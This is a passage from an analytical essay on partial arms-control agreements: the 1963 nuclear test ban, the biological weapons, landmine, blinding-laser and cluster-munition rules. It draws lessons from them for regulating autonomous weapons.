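But the Soviets would not discuss what an inspection would consist of, and Goodby doubted that the Senate would have approved a treaty with three inspections. A treaty needs the votes of two-thirds of senators, and testimony against it by the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, would have defeated it. In the State Department's *Memorandum From the Joint Chiefs of Staff to Secretary of Defense McNamara*, the Chiefs had said they did not oppose a "fully effective" ban, which in practice meant one with verification that Moscow would never accept. The State Department's *Unsigned Memorandum to McNamara, July 16* (1963) records their view that a full ban was incompatible with national security if it lacked adequate on-site verification and did not permit continued testing below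 the level that instruments could detect.

When the American negotiator Averell Harriman raised a full ban in Moscow on 15 July, Khrushchev withdrew all his earlier offers on inspection. He compared promises not to spy to a cat's promise to eat only mice and leave the bacon alone. Burr and Montford think that other problems would have prevented an agreement even if the two sides had settled on a number of inspections.

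So a full ban was almost certainly unavailable that summer. In the terms of the earlier bargaining example, the package would have failed, and splitting it lost nothing at the time. But there were options between a full ban and the treaty the three governments signed. In June, American and British officials discussed a yearly quota of underground tests, and Kennedy's advisers briefly returned to the idea on 9 July. A quota would have restrained displacement, but it would also have required a reliable way to count the tests, which was the problem everyone was trying to avoid.

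The narrow deal was also hard to reach. Moscow rejected it in 1959, in 1961 and again in August 1962, when Goodby and his colleagues presented two draft treaties, one full and one partial. It became possible in 1963 mostly because of events outside the talks. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had frightened both governments. In June 1963 Kennedy made a conciliatory speech and announced that the United States would not be the first to resume atmospheric tests. Khrushchev was also quarrelling with China, which was about to become a nuclear power, and Harriman believed the Soviet leader wanted to use the treaty to isolate it. Once both leaders wanted an agreement, the negotiators took about ten days to finish a text drafted a year earlier.

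### What Senate approval cost

In his *Special Message to the Senate on the Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, Kennedy (1963) called the treaty the first concrete result of eighteen years of effort and hoped it would lead to further measures. He also had to persuade senators that it would not weaken the country. In his September *Letter to Senate Leaders Restating the Administration's Views*, Kennedy (1963) set out to "dispel any fears" about nuclear defences under the treaty. The Senate approved it on 24 September by 80 votes to 19.

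The support of the Joint Chiefs was essential to that margin. As late as April they had argued that only a vigorous test programme "in all environments" could maintain American superiority. In August they reviewed the finished text, having decided, according to State Department's *JCS Statement on the Three-Environment Nuclear Test Ban Treaty, August 12*, to set aside their earlier positions. They then backed the treaty subject to four "safeguards". Congressional Research Service's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* describes these as compensation for the disadvantages and risks that the Chiefs saw in it. The government had to:

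- run an aggressive programme of underground tests
- keep the weapons laboratories strong
- stay ready to resume atmospheric tests
- improve its ability to monitor foreign tests

Kennedy's adviser Carl Kaysen later called this a "high price". The third safeguard alone kept ships, aircraft, laboratories and staff on standby until 1993 for tests that the treaty banned, at a total cost of $1.6 billion to $3 billion.

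The United States would surely have gone on testing without any treaty. The two superpowers had set off more than 200 explosions in 1961 and 1962. But after August 1963 underground testing was no longer just something negotiators had failed to prohibit, because the administration had promised it to its own military. The same could happen with a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, if a defence ministry agreed to it in return for a guaranteed budget for the kinds that target vehicles. The government would then have to weigh the treaty's clause about future negotiations against its promise to the ministry.

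### The tests go underground

In 1973 the bulletin of the International Atomic Energy Agency marked the treaty's tenth anniversary with several articles. Delcoigne's *The Test Ban Treaty* introduced the set. It includes a count of nuclear explosions that Frank Barnaby, director of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, based on a list of announced and presumed tests compiled by Swedish defence researchers.

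| Country | Atmosphere, July 1945 to 4 August 1963 | Underground or underwater, same period | Atmosphere, 5 August 1963 to 1 July 1973 | Underground or underwater, same period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 193 | 111 | 0 | 261 |
| Soviet Union | 161 | 3 | 0 | 121 |
| Britain | 21 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| France | 4 | 4 | 29 | 9 |
| China | 0 | 0 | 14 | 1 |
| All | 379 | 120 | 43 | 394 |

These figures are unofficial, and other counts differ. The National Security Archive (2013) gives 331 American and 221 Soviet atmospheric tests before the treaty. The American number is closer to Barnaby's total for American tests of every kind, so it may include underground tests.

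The three signatories carried out 375 atmospheric tests before the treaty and none after it, but their underground or underwater tests rose from 116 to 384. On Barnaby's figures, the Soviet Union averaged about 12 tests a year both before the treaty (counting from its first test in 1949) and after it. The American average rose from about 17 to 26, and only Britain nearly stopped testing.

A yearly average for the period before 1963 hides large swings, from almost no testing in 1959 and 1960 to a record 133 explosions in 1962. The move underground had also begun before the treaty, and 54 of the 1962 tests were outside the atmosphere. Burr and Montford note that in October 1961 the American laboratories planned to continue the costlier underground tests partly to improve their techniques in case an atmospheric ban came. The treaty itself more clearly displaced Soviet testing, since the Soviet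 Union had conducted only three underground or underwater tests before August 1963.

This displacement also helped make the treaty possible. Barnaby points out that underground testing had become practical by 1963, so the superpowers were giving up much less. He found no visible slowing of their arms race, apart from limits on very large thermonuclear weapons whose military usefulness was doubtful.

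Macmillan's loophole also turned out to be real. An American intelligence report of April 1964, published by the National Security Archive, found that neither geology nor cost would prevent a would-be nuclear power from testing underground. India, which had joined the treaty, set off its first nuclear explosion in 1974, underground.

The treaty reduced radioactive fallout. Philip Farley, a former American arms control official, wrote in the anniversary collection that about a tenth as much strontium-90, a long-lived radioactive substance, was falling to earth each year as in 1963. Without the treaty there would have been much more fallout, since testing was at its peak in 1962. A study that Burr and Montford cite tentatively concluded that fallout from the 1950s may have caused more than 11,000 deaths in the United States. China and France refused to sign and kept testing in the atmosphere,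 China until 1980, but they carried out far fewer tests than the superpowers had.

The partial ban's benefit came from stopping atmospheric explosions, even if testing continued underground. The ban was also easy to police because atmospheric tests spread debris that other countries can detect from outside. Outsiders could not easily tell what an autonomous weapon is searching for.

### What became of the promise

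The 1963 treaty has a follow-on clause, the first of the four signs of a narrow agreement's effect. Its preamble commits the three original parties to seek an end to all test explosions "for all time", and its first article refers to the same goal. Neither passage specifies a date or a forum for reaching it.

Little happened for ten years. Barnaby wrote in 1973 that there had been "no substantial negotiations" on underground tests, and that the main parties had not moved on verification since 1963 even though seismology had improved greatly. By contrast, their delegates had met hundreds of times in Geneva between 1958 and 1962. This suggests that the preamble's commitment had very little effect, but it was not forgotten. In a Nixon-era memorandum published by the State Department, the Joint Chiefs acknowledged the commitment and worried that foreign and domestic demands might force early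 acceptance of a full ban without adequate verification.

Diplomats did use the time for other agreements. The Outer Space Treaty and a treaty keeping nuclear weapons out of Latin America followed in 1967, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968. Barnaby doubted that states would have negotiated the Non-Proliferation Treaty without the partial test ban. In February 1963, American arms control analysts had argued that a test ban would make other measures against the spread of nuclear weapons more likely. If they were right, the partial ban was a stepping stone to other arms control agreements rather than to the full test ban sought in its preamble.

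The 1963 treaty also shaped the wording of later ones. The Non-Proliferation Treaty repeated the aim of a full test ban, and Delcoigne thought it turned the 1963 promise not to help others test into a stronger obligation. Later treaties adopted versions of the 1963 withdrawal clause as well. That clause, included to satisfy the Senate, let any party leave on three months' notice if it decided that "extraordinary events" had jeopardized its supreme interests. Barnaby considered this much too easy and reported that attempts to tighten the clause had been only partly successful. The full ban of 1996 uses much the same wording.

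When the superpowers returned to the issue of testing, they again settled for a partial measure. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. The National Security Archive reports that Nixon accepted it because Moscow kept asking for a full ban, which the Pentagon opposed. The limit was more than seven times the one the United States had offered in 1960. It matched the higher of two thresholds, 100 and 150 kilotons, that Harold Brown, one of Eisenhower's scientific advisers, had suggested in December 1959.

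President Carter thought thresholds irrelevant and wanted testing to end altogether. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain negotiated from 1977 to 1980, but the talks stalled amid Pentagon doubts and worsening Cold War relations. Defense Department records show that during this period the Joint Chiefs insisted on an "aggressive, comprehensive underground test" programme in keeping with the safeguards to the 1963 treaty. This comes close to the third sign, in which parties cite the narrow agreement to refuse more. However, the Chiefs made this argument inside the government, while in public Washington continued to say, as it had before 1963, that it favoured a full ban and objected only to the verification. The Chiefs had also wanted underground tests before there were any safeguards to cite, so the treaty mainly gave them a better argument.

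The partial treaty could also be amended into a full ban, and a third of its parties could call a conference to consider it. In January 1991 states met in New York to discuss extending the ban to underground tests. Any amendment needed the consent of all three original parties, and the United States refused, so the treaty stayed the same. Founders who give themselves a veto can block a majority that wants to widen a narrow agreement.

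The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT), which bans every nuclear explosion, came in 1996, after the Cold War had ended and the United States had stopped testing in 1992. China and France, which had rejected the partial treaty, both signed. But the CTBT cannot take effect until 44 named states with nuclear technology have ratified it. In 1999 only 48 US senators voted to ratify it, short of the 67 needed, as MacDonald (2013) recounts in *The Partial Test Ban Treaty*. Some opponents doubted that anyone could detect cheating, and others worried about maintaining old warheads without testing them. In 2013 eight of the 44 states, including the United States and China, had still not ratified the treaty. Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023.

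The 1963 treaty probably deserves little credit for the text of 1996, because the end of the Cold War explains the timing so well. But it may have helped unintentionally. The Chiefs' fourth safeguard committed the government to better monitoring of foreign tests, and the American detection network expanded considerably in the years that followed. By 2003, according to Burr and Montford, instruments could detect explosions above one kiloton with high probability. The bargain that kept American underground tests going also paid for some of the equipment that weakened the old objection to banning them.

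### Whether the treaty quieted the public

Fallout had made nuclear testing a popular issue, and the treaty removed most of that fallout. This is mostly why some people praise the treaty as a public health success and others blame it for ending the campaign against testing.

Some officials foresaw the effect. In August 1963 the Joint Chiefs listed "euphoria in the world" among the treaty's disadvantages, because they feared that people would become less vigilant about the Cold War. Ten years later, in the anniversary collection that Delcoigne introduced, Michael Wright, who had negotiated for Britain in Geneva, described a "slackening of the major impulse" towards international control of arms. He answered the joke that the treaty was a clean air bill by saying that most of the negotiators had seen it as arms control and as a step towards more.

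The historian Paul Boyer, writing in the 1980s, studied how Americans went from fear of the bomb to something like indifference between 1963 and 1980. He thought the treaty contributed by making it seem that governments had the danger under control and by putting the explosions out of sight. His other reasons included the comforting theory of deterrence, the appeal of civilian nuclear power and the Vietnam War, which occupied many people who might otherwise have campaigned against nuclear weapons.

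These explanations are difficult to separate. American combat troops arrived in Vietnam in large numbers only from 1965, so a collapse in activism during 1963 and 1964 would be evidence against the war as the main cause. But relations between the superpowers also improved in those years, after the Cuban missile crisis, and war between them seemed less likely. That improvement helped to produce the treaty, and it could have calmed the public even without one.

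Governments also helped keep the tests out of sight. Underground explosions sometimes leaked radioactive gas and particles across borders, which may have violated the treaty. Documents from the National Security Archive show that the State Department and Moscow exchanged complaints about this in private. In December 1971 an American official told a British diplomat that a "gentlemen's agreement against publicizing venting incidents" suited both superpowers. It isn't clear that they ever made an explicit agreement, but American newspaper coverage of the complaints dried up after 1967. Leaks too big to hide could provoke a strong reaction. In December 1970 a test in Nevada called Baneberry sent up a radioactive cloud 8,000 feet high. It made front pages, and the United States suspended underground tests for six months. Secrecy therefore explains some of the fall in public pressure, and both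 governments had more reason to maintain it once underground testing was the only kind they had left.

After the 1963 treaty, protest still centred on atmospheric tests. In 1973 Barnaby described a growing international campaign against those by France and China, which had carried out 43 since the treaty. The superpowers had by then set off 382 explosions underground. Underground tests also met some opposition (American ones in Alaska strained relations with Canada), but Barnaby expected the campaign to end with France and China testing underground as well. France stopped testing in the atmosphere the following year and moved its tests underground. The campaign had helped to enforce the ban on atmospheric tests but had not extended it to underground ones.

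Even so, continued public pressure after 1963 might not have won a full ban. In the early 1980s a mass movement returned in the United States, demanding a freeze on the testing, production and deployment of nuclear weapons. It drew large crowds without fallout to alarm people, but the Reagan administration did not agree to a test ban. Steady pressure after 1963 might have brought serious talks before 1977, but it would have met the same opposition from the Joint Chiefs and the same refusal by Moscow to let inspectors in.

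## Partial rules for biological weapons, landmines, blinding lasers and cluster munitions

In 1963 three governments banned the nuclear tests they could monitor from a distance and left the rest for later. In 1971, largely because of similar limits on monitoring, they dealt with biological weapons separately from chemical ones. Partial rules on blinding lasers and landmines followed in the 1990s, and a dispute over a partial rule on cluster munitions ended in 2011. People cite these cases in arguments about autonomous weapons.

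For each weapon, it helps to know what governments agreed on first and why, what they left out, and how long those gaps remained. Treaty texts and meeting records also show whether the four signs appeared: a follow-on clause, reused wording, parties citing the agreement to refuse further rules, and falling attention.

### Biological weapons without chemical ones

Diplomats had long treated germs and poison gas as one problem. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 forbade the use of both in war, but it was already a compromise. According to *The Projected Chemical Weapons Convention*, a 1989 guide to the later chemical talks by UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, the United States first proposed a ban on exporting chemical weapons. Many states objected that this favoured countries that already had or could make the weapons. Many also rejected a ban on production, so the conference settled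 for a ban on use, and Poland persuaded it to include biological weapons. About 40 states reserved the right to retaliate with gas, and all states remained free to make and store it.

A British working paper, described by UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, suggested dealing with biological weapons before chemical ones, and in July 1969 Britain offered a draft treaty. The Soviet Union and its allies answered in September with a draft that covered both. The U.S. Department of State's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological*, a short history printed with the treaty text, sets out the arguments. Washington sided with Britain. It argued that armies had used chemical weapons in modern war, and that the many states keeping stocks as a deterrent would not give them up without reliable assurance that everyone else was doing the same. Biological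 weapons raised fewer difficulties, so the Americans saw no reason to delay an agreement on them. Moscow replied that the two belonged together and that a separate treaty might intensify the chemical arms race. In effect, it was predicting that a narrow agreement would take the place of a broader one.

In November 1969 President Nixon renounced biological weapons unconditionally, without waiting for a treaty. This weakened the bargaining position of governments that wanted a joint ban on chemical and biological weapons. They could still refuse to support a separate biological treaty, but the United States had already given up the weapons, so it would lose little from their refusal except a Soviet promise to do the same.

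Twelve states, among them India, Mexico and Sweden, argued in August 1970 that negotiators should deal with chemical and biological weapons together, and the General Assembly commended their approach. On 30 March 1971, the Soviet Union dropped its objection to separating them and introduced a draft on biological weapons alone. According to Hansard's *Treaty on Chemical and Biological Warfare*, the British minister Joseph Godber told Parliament that Moscow had accepted the basis Britain had been advocating since 1968.

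Mexico made the best objection to a separate treaty on biological weapons. The United Nations' *Report of the Conference of the Committee on Disarmament* (1971) records Mexico's view that states could renounce biological weapons one by one while they negotiated a treaty on both biological and chemical weapons. That would have secured most of the immediate benefit and kept the treaty as a bargaining chip. Once it was clear that the separate treaty would go ahead, Mexico proposed a moratorium on making highly toxic chemical agents until states reached a comprehensive agreement. The final text does not include the moratorium. Eleven delegations, including Mexico's, also pressed for a stronger promise to keep negotiating.

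The General Assembly endorsed the treaty in December 1971 by 110 votes to none. France abstained, partly because it feared that the treaty might weaken the 1925 ban on using gas. China, which had not taken part in the talks, later called the treaty a "sham" for leaving out chemical weapons. Supporters described it as a beginning. One American senator hoped, in the Congressional Record, that it would be "a first step to the wider goal" of eliminating chemical weapons.

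The Biological Weapons Convention's follow-on clause is much stronger than the one in the 1963 test ban. Article IX commits each party "to continue negotiations in good faith with a view to reaching early agreement" on chemical weapons. Article XII requires a conference five years after the treaty takes effect, partly to review whether the parties are keeping this commitment. But the treaty sets no deadline for an agreement on chemical weapons.

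That conference was due in March 1980. The same month, the Geneva disarmament committee set up its first working group on chemical weapons, after twelve years of discussing them only in plenary meetings. The clause may have contributed, but the United States and the Soviet Union had been holding their own talks on chemical weapons since the 1970s, and governments had just reorganised the committee, so it might have set up a working group anyway.

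Meanwhile, the chemical ban "languished until the 1980s", according to the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament eLearning's *Evolution of the norm against chemical weapons*. UNODA's *Chemical Weapons* estimates that 25 states were developing chemical weapons capabilities by the 1970s and 1980s. Iraq used gas repeatedly in its war with Iran, and in March 1988 its forces killed around 5,000 people in the Kurdish town of Halabja, according to Peace Magazine's *The Chemical Weapons Ban*.

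The biological treaty probably caused little of this. Iraq acted because it was at war and feared a neighbour. The United States made no new chemical weapons between 1969 and 1987, so it did not replace its abandoned biological programme with a chemical one. The Soviet Union kept making chemical weapons, but it also ran a huge secret biological programme after signing the ban, as Boris Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992. The worst known breach was therefore of the biological ban itself, which provided no inspectors to find it.

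Iraq's attacks probably did more for the chemical ban than Article IX. Walker dates the start of serious negotiations to April 1984, a month after a UN report on those attacks. The United States submitted a draft treaty that year, and negotiators built their rolling text on it. The committee's mandate still excluded "final drafting". Most delegations wanted to remove that limit, but the United States refused, and UNIDIR found no public explanation. In 1987 the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections, which it had resisted for decades, and the Cold War ended soon afterwards. Negotiators finished the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1992. ADST reports that 130 states signed it within two days in January 1993, and it took effect in 1997 with 87 parties.

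The biological and chemical weapons treaties were signed twenty-one years apart. The United States and the Soviet Union probably could not have agreed on a joint treaty in 1971, because the Americans would not give up their chemical stocks without inspections and the Soviets would not admit inspectors. Separating the two bans is therefore unlikely to have delayed the chemical one by much, and it may have helped a little with the drafting. The biological treaty bans agents "of types and in quantities" that have no peaceful justification, since the same microbe can be used in a vaccine or a weapon, and the chemical convention applies a similar test to toxic chemicals.

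The ban on biological weapons may be weaker because it came before the ban on chemical weapons. The chemical convention has a permanent organisation with inspectors. The biological convention, which governments concluded when they could not agree on inspections, still has no such organisation. Its parties spent years trying to add a verification protocol and failed, as the legal scholar Tuzmukhamedov notes in *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological*. A joint treaty in 1993 might have covered both kinds of weapon with one inspectorate, but it might not have, since a biological programme fits into ordinary laboratories and is harder to inspect.

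The one successful linkage happened in the US Senate. The United States had not ratified the Geneva Protocol, and by the early 1970s senators and the executive branch disagreed about whether it covered herbicides and tear gas. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee received the biological weapons treaty in August 1972 and held it until the executive branch resolved that dispute. In December 1974 the Senate approved both agreements unanimously. Delaying a popular, narrow treaty for two years may have helped bring the country into the older ban on using gas.

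### Landmines

A 1980 protocol to the CCW set the first modern rules on landmines. It restricted how armies could use mines but did not prohibit anti-personnel ones. *Regulating new tools of warfare*, a review of earlier treaties by the Canadian research group Project Ploughshares, reports that the protocol had limited support and poor adherence, and that people at first saw it as a failure.

In the following years, field hospitals and human rights groups documented how many people mines were maiming, often long after the fighting ended. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines began in 1992 and grew to more than a thousand organisations. Governments reopened the protocol in 1995 and agreed on a stronger version on 3 May 1996.

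Lewis (2015), in *The Case for Regulating Fully Autonomous Weapons*, explains that under that version armies may lay mines only on or against military objectives, must presume that homes and schools are civilian, and may not treat several separate objectives as one target. Anti-personnel mines must also be detectable. Those laid outside fenced and guarded fields must destroy themselves, with no more than one in ten failing to do so within 30 days. Governments could take up to nine years to meet the technical requirements. But armies could still use ordinary long-lived mines in marked fields, and campaigners were appalled.

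In October 1996 Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments to return within about a year to sign a complete ban on anti-personnel mines. The negotiations took place outside the UN. States could decide by a two-thirds majority if consensus failed, but only those that backed the aim of a ban had full voting rights. China, India and Russia stayed away. The United States attended, tried to weaken the text and did not sign. Governments began signing the ban in Ottawa on 3 December 1997, nineteen months after the weak protocol.

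The weak rule may have helped the campaign for a ban by disappointing people. It gave critics a text to attack and showed that a forum run by consensus would not produce a ban. Supporters of the ban left that forum within months.

Several facts suggest that the protocol itself deserves little credit. Belgium had already adopted a national ban, other governments had publicly endorsed one, and broad agreement in favour of a ban had formed before the talks moved. The 1980 protocol was disappointing too, yet it produced no breakaway treaty for over a decade, because no large campaign yet existed to make use of the disappointment. In November 2006 the CCW's members failed to agree even to negotiate a ban on cluster munitions, and Norway started a separate process a few months later. Complete failure seems to have prompted a breakaway about as well as a weak agreement did. In both cases, the move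 depended on enough governments being ready to leave.

Later texts reused some of the 1996 protocol's wording. The protocol defines an anti-personnel mine as one "primarily designed" to explode at the presence, proximity or contact of a person. The Ottawa treaty repeats the definition but drops "primarily", which critics had considered a loophole. The ICRC's proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people also uses the terms presence, proximity or contact.

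The protocol also gave governments something to cite when they refused stricter rules. India has explained its abstentions on UN resolutions supporting the Ottawa treaty by pointing to the 1996 protocol, which it praises for respecting the defence needs of states with long borders. This is a fairly clear example of the third sign. It does not show that India would have joined the ban without the protocol, which is doubtful given its border with Pakistan.

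The Ottawa treaty is narrow by the standards used for autonomous weapons. It bans mines that people set off but not mines that vehicles set off, even those that also explode when someone tries to remove them. CCW members discussed tighter rules for anti-vehicle mines from 2002 to 2006 without reaching agreement, and no treaty has banned them since. This is the closest precedent for whether a ban on autonomous weapons that target people would grow to cover those that target vehicles. It is discouraging but not conclusive, because anti-vehicle mines harm fewer civilians and armies value them more, which made them harder to ban.

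The ban has also begun to lose members. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland notified the UN in 2025 that they were withdrawing, citing the threat from Russia, and all five had left by the end of February 2026. Ukraine announced in July 2025 that it was suspending its participation. Other parties objected because the treaty has no provision for suspension, and a withdrawal cannot take effect while the departing state is at war. More than 160 states remain parties.

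The five states that left the landmine ban are still bound by the weaker 1996 protocol. Without it, they would have gone from a total ban to almost no specific limits on mines. A general human control rule agreed without Russia could lose the same members for the same reason, and a weaker agreement might then serve as a fallback. The weaker agreement would have this advantage whether or not it leads to the general rule.

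### Blinding lasers

The ban on blinding laser weapons is the most admired of the four partial rules, and one of the narrowest. Sweden and Switzerland began seeking a ban on lasers designed to destroy people's eyesight in 1986. The ICRC held four meetings of experts between 1989 and 1991, relying on persuasion more than publicity. The United States at first opposed a ban but later supported one. CCW members adopted the ban as a protocol in October 1995, before armies had used such weapons on any scale.

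France, Germany and others wanted a broader rule that would prohibit deliberate blinding as a method of warfare, whatever device an army used. Britain and the United States wanted to prohibit only weapons designed to blind permanently, and the American position prevailed in a closed meeting.

The Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons is narrow. It prohibits the use and transfer of laser weapons "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness to the naked eye, or to an eye with ordinary glasses or contact lenses, and it defines permanent blindness by a standard eye test. It does not prohibit states from developing or keeping these weapons. It also exempts blindness caused incidentally by legitimate laser use, including use against optical equipment, so a laser aimed at a tank's sights remains lawful even if it blinds the gunner.

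*Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, a 2022 study by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, attributes part of the ban's success to this narrowness. Armies can still use dazzlers, which blind people temporarily, so they gave up little. The study measures success by whether states hold back from a weapon, and by that measure the protocol has worked very well.

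The protocol on blinding lasers contains no commitment to negotiate on other lasers, and states have not amended it in 31 years. Several armed forces now have or are testing lasers that burn through drones and missiles. Nobody seems to have cited the protocol as a reason to refuse wider limits, mostly because hardly anyone has asked for them. The small campaign achieved its aim and its members moved on to other issues. The protocol therefore seems to have neither led to wider limits nor prevented them. France and Germany could perhaps have won their broader text if the United States had not had a narrower one to offer, but because agreement required consensus, the more likely alternative was no protocol at all.

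The protocol separates harm to people from harm to objects, as the proposed ban on anti-personnel autonomous weapons would. However, a laser designed to blind is a different device from one that burns metal, whereas an autonomous weapon might need only new software to switch from targeting vehicles to targeting people. The distinction would therefore be harder to maintain for autonomous weapons.

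### Cluster munitions

A treaty banned cluster munitions before any weaker treaty restricted them. These are bombs, shells or rockets that scatter many small explosives over an area, some of which fail to explode and later kill civilians. A 2003 CCW protocol covered the clearing of unexploded weapons after a war but did not restrict the weapons themselves. When CCW members failed to begin work on a ban in 2006, 25 of them backed a declaration presented by Sweden. Norway then took the issue outside the CCW, and a 2008 treaty banned the use, production, transfer and stockpiling of cluster munitions.

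The treaty is strong, but its definition of cluster munitions leaves out munitions with fewer than ten submunitions if each one weighs more than four kilograms, is designed to detect and engage a single target object, and can destroy and deactivate itself electronically. In practice, this exempts shells that release two submunitions, which use their own sensors to search for armoured vehicles. Negotiators trying to protect civilians thus treated a weapon's ability to find its own target as a point in its favour.

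The United States, Russia and China did not join the Convention on Cluster Munitions. Lewis notes that states outside the treaty cited military necessity but signalled that they would accept some regulation through the CCW. Their proposal, which governments considered in November 2011, would have banned cluster munitions made before 1980. Newer ones could have stayed in service if they met a reliability standard or had a safeguard such as self-destruction, and governments could have delayed full compliance for up to twelve years.

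About fifty governments opposed the draft, as did the ICRC and the campaigners behind the 2008 treaty. Some objected that it would achieve too little. Many also feared that a second, UN-approved treaty would make it respectable to use weapons that the first had just stigmatised. The American delegation argued that the draft would have covered stockpiles held by states that had not joined the 2008 treaty. The draft failed for lack of consensus, and the CCW has not returned to the idea.

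Cluster munitions are the only one of the four cases in which governments turned down a partial rule because they thought it would act as a ceiling. This is good evidence that experienced negotiators take the danger seriously. It is much less clear whether they were right, because the weak rule was never adopted. The Pentagon had planned that by the end of 2018 it would stop using cluster munitions that leave more than 1 per cent of their submunitions unexploded, but it dropped the plan in 2017 and began sending such weapons to Ukraine in 2023. A binding protocol might have hindered some of this, although the long transition period could have allowed much of it. In March 2025 Lithuania became the first state to leave the 2008 treaty.

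The fear also depended on timing. By 2011 a strong standard already existed that a weaker one could undercut, whereas governments adopted the weak landmine protocol in 1996, before there was a ban to undermine. No general human control rule exists yet, so a narrow agreement on autonomous weapons would be closer to the landmine case, at least until a large group of states begins drafting something stronger.

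### Comparing the four

| | Biological weapons | Landmines | Blinding lasers | Cluster munitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial rule | 1972 convention | 1996 CCW protocol | 1995 CCW protocol | CCW draft, rejected in 2011 |
| What it left open | Chemical weapons | Most kinds of mine, under restrictions | Other lasers and incidental blinding | Newer models with safeguards |
| Why it was partial | Stocks kept for deterrence, and no agreement on inspection | Consensus among states that wanted to keep mines | American and British preference for a narrow text | Major owners had refused the full ban |
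| The broader rule | 1993 chemical convention | 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines, without several major powers | None | 2008 ban, already in force |
| Time between them | 21 years | 19 months | 31 years so far | Broader rule came first |
| Follow-on clause | Yes, with a review conference but no deadline | No promise of a ban | None | Not applicable |
| Wording reused | Yes | Yes, with a loophole removed | None in a broader laser rule | Not applicable |
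| Cited to refuse more | No clear case | Yes, by India | No clear case | Opponents feared it |
| Attention afterwards | Continued, but slowly | Rose sharply | Fell | Fell in the CCW |

The follow-on clause is a poor predictor of how soon a broader rule comes. A broader rule came 21 years after the one partial rule with a serious promise of further negotiation, while the landmine protocol contained no promise of a ban and a ban followed almost at once. Public attention fits the outcomes better, but this is weak evidence that attention caused them, because a campaign strong enough to win the broader rule would also have kept attention high, whatever the partial rule said.

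How long a ban took depends on which earlier agreement one counts from. The ban on anti-personnel mines came 17 years after the 1980 protocol. The chemical weapons ban came 68 years after the 1925 Geneva Protocol, with the biological convention as a step in between. A supporter of small steps can nearly always find an earlier, weaker agreement to count as the first.

Project Ploughshares examined six treaties and found that less restrictive agreements had preceded all of them. But all six treaties succeeded, so the sample leaves out partial rules that never led to broader ones, such as the CCW's 1980 protocol on incendiary weapons. It restricts air-dropped incendiary weapons more tightly than ground-launched ones, and campaigners have tried for years to close the gap without success. The four cases here have a milder form of the same problem, since people discuss them because they are famous.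 A fair test would need every partial weapons rule, including the forgotten ones, and some idea of which broader rules states might have adopted.

The end of the Cold War makes these cases harder to interpret. The chemical convention, the laser protocol, both landmine agreements and the full nuclear test ban all date from 1993 to 1997. By then, relations between Washington and Moscow had improved, inspections had become acceptable, and governments had begun to give more weight to civilian safety. Nearly any partial agreement from the 1970s or 1980s would therefore have appeared by 1997 to have led to a broader one. The cases also influenced one another. Many campaigners against cluster munitions had learned to campaign by working on landmines, so the four cases provide less evidence than four independent ones would.

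CNAS thinks the 1997 mine ban probably made the 2008 cluster munitions ban possible, and this seems right. But each was a strong treaty on one type of weapon, so the example is little evidence about the effects of weak treaties.

### What the cases imply for autonomous weapons

In 2020 the political scientists Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer compared the campaign against autonomous weapons with those against blinding lasers and anti-personnel mines, and concluded that campaigners were copying past successes too closely. Mines and blinding lasers are recognisable kinds of weapon, and the injuries they cause are easy to picture. Rosert and Sauer describe autonomy as a function that designers can add to almost any weapon and that operators may be able to switch on and off. Autonomous weapons also leave no characteristic wound, and the argument that they cannot tell soldiers from civilians could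 weaken as the technology improves.

They therefore advised campaigners to rely more on human dignity and to ask for a positive duty in humanitarian law to keep meaningful human control, which would be a general human control rule. Their reasoning counts against starting with a ban on one class of autonomous weapon, because such a class is hard to define. A ban on autonomous weapons that target people would partly meet this objection, since it depends on what triggers an attack and does not require a complete definition of autonomy, but inspection would remain a problem.

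Rosert and Sauer also argued against leaving the CCW too soon. Only 30 states then supported a ban, and no influential government was leading the effort as Canada had on mines and Norway on cluster munitions. They proposed that the CCW itself try majority voting, which its text does not rule out. Since then, 163 states have voted in the General Assembly's First Committee for negotiations on an instrument, so a lack of support is no longer the obvious obstacle. Still, voting for talks commits a state to far less than signing the result. Rosert and Sauer acknowledge that their comparison cannot show which ingredients of a successful campaign matter most. It also includes no failed campaign, since both historical cases succeeded.

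Lewis draws almost the opposite lesson from landmines. He thinks the law of war should minimise suffering, and he wants to regulate autonomous weapons rather than ban them because he expects the United States, China and Russia to accept regulation. In his view, the states that rejected the Ottawa treaty have mostly complied with the 1996 protocol, and partial compliance by powerful states does more good than a ban they never sign. He would copy the protocol's method and vary the limits according to the weapon's sensors, the number of civilians nearby, whether enemy fighters wear uniforms and how closely a person supervises the weapon. A robotic submarine far from civilians would face few restrictions, while using autonomous weapons in densely populated areas might be illegal for now.

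Lewis's claim about compliance should be read with caution, because a state can comply with an easy rule by doing what it would have done anyway. He concedes that there have been breaches, and since he wrote, Russian forces have booby-trapped houses in Ukraine even though Russia is a party to the 1996 protocol.

He expects modest rules to help with stronger ones. He argues that voluntary codes often become treaties, and that a ban, if one later proves necessary, will be easier to build on existing rules than from nothing. He offers no weapons case in which a modest rule led to a ban, and the landmine history fits his account badly, because the ban's supporters went around the 1996 protocol. He also cites evidence for the reverse effect, that pressure from the Ottawa ban changed the policy of the United States, which had not joined it. In 2014 the United States announced limits on its mines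 and said it hoped to join eventually. It later loosened those limits, restored them, and in 2024 agreed to supply anti-personnel mines to Ukraine.

The regulation Lewis wants would also be broad, applying fairly modest requirements to every autonomous weapon. His argument therefore supports the second tier of a two-tier instrument better than it supports a separate ban on targeting people.

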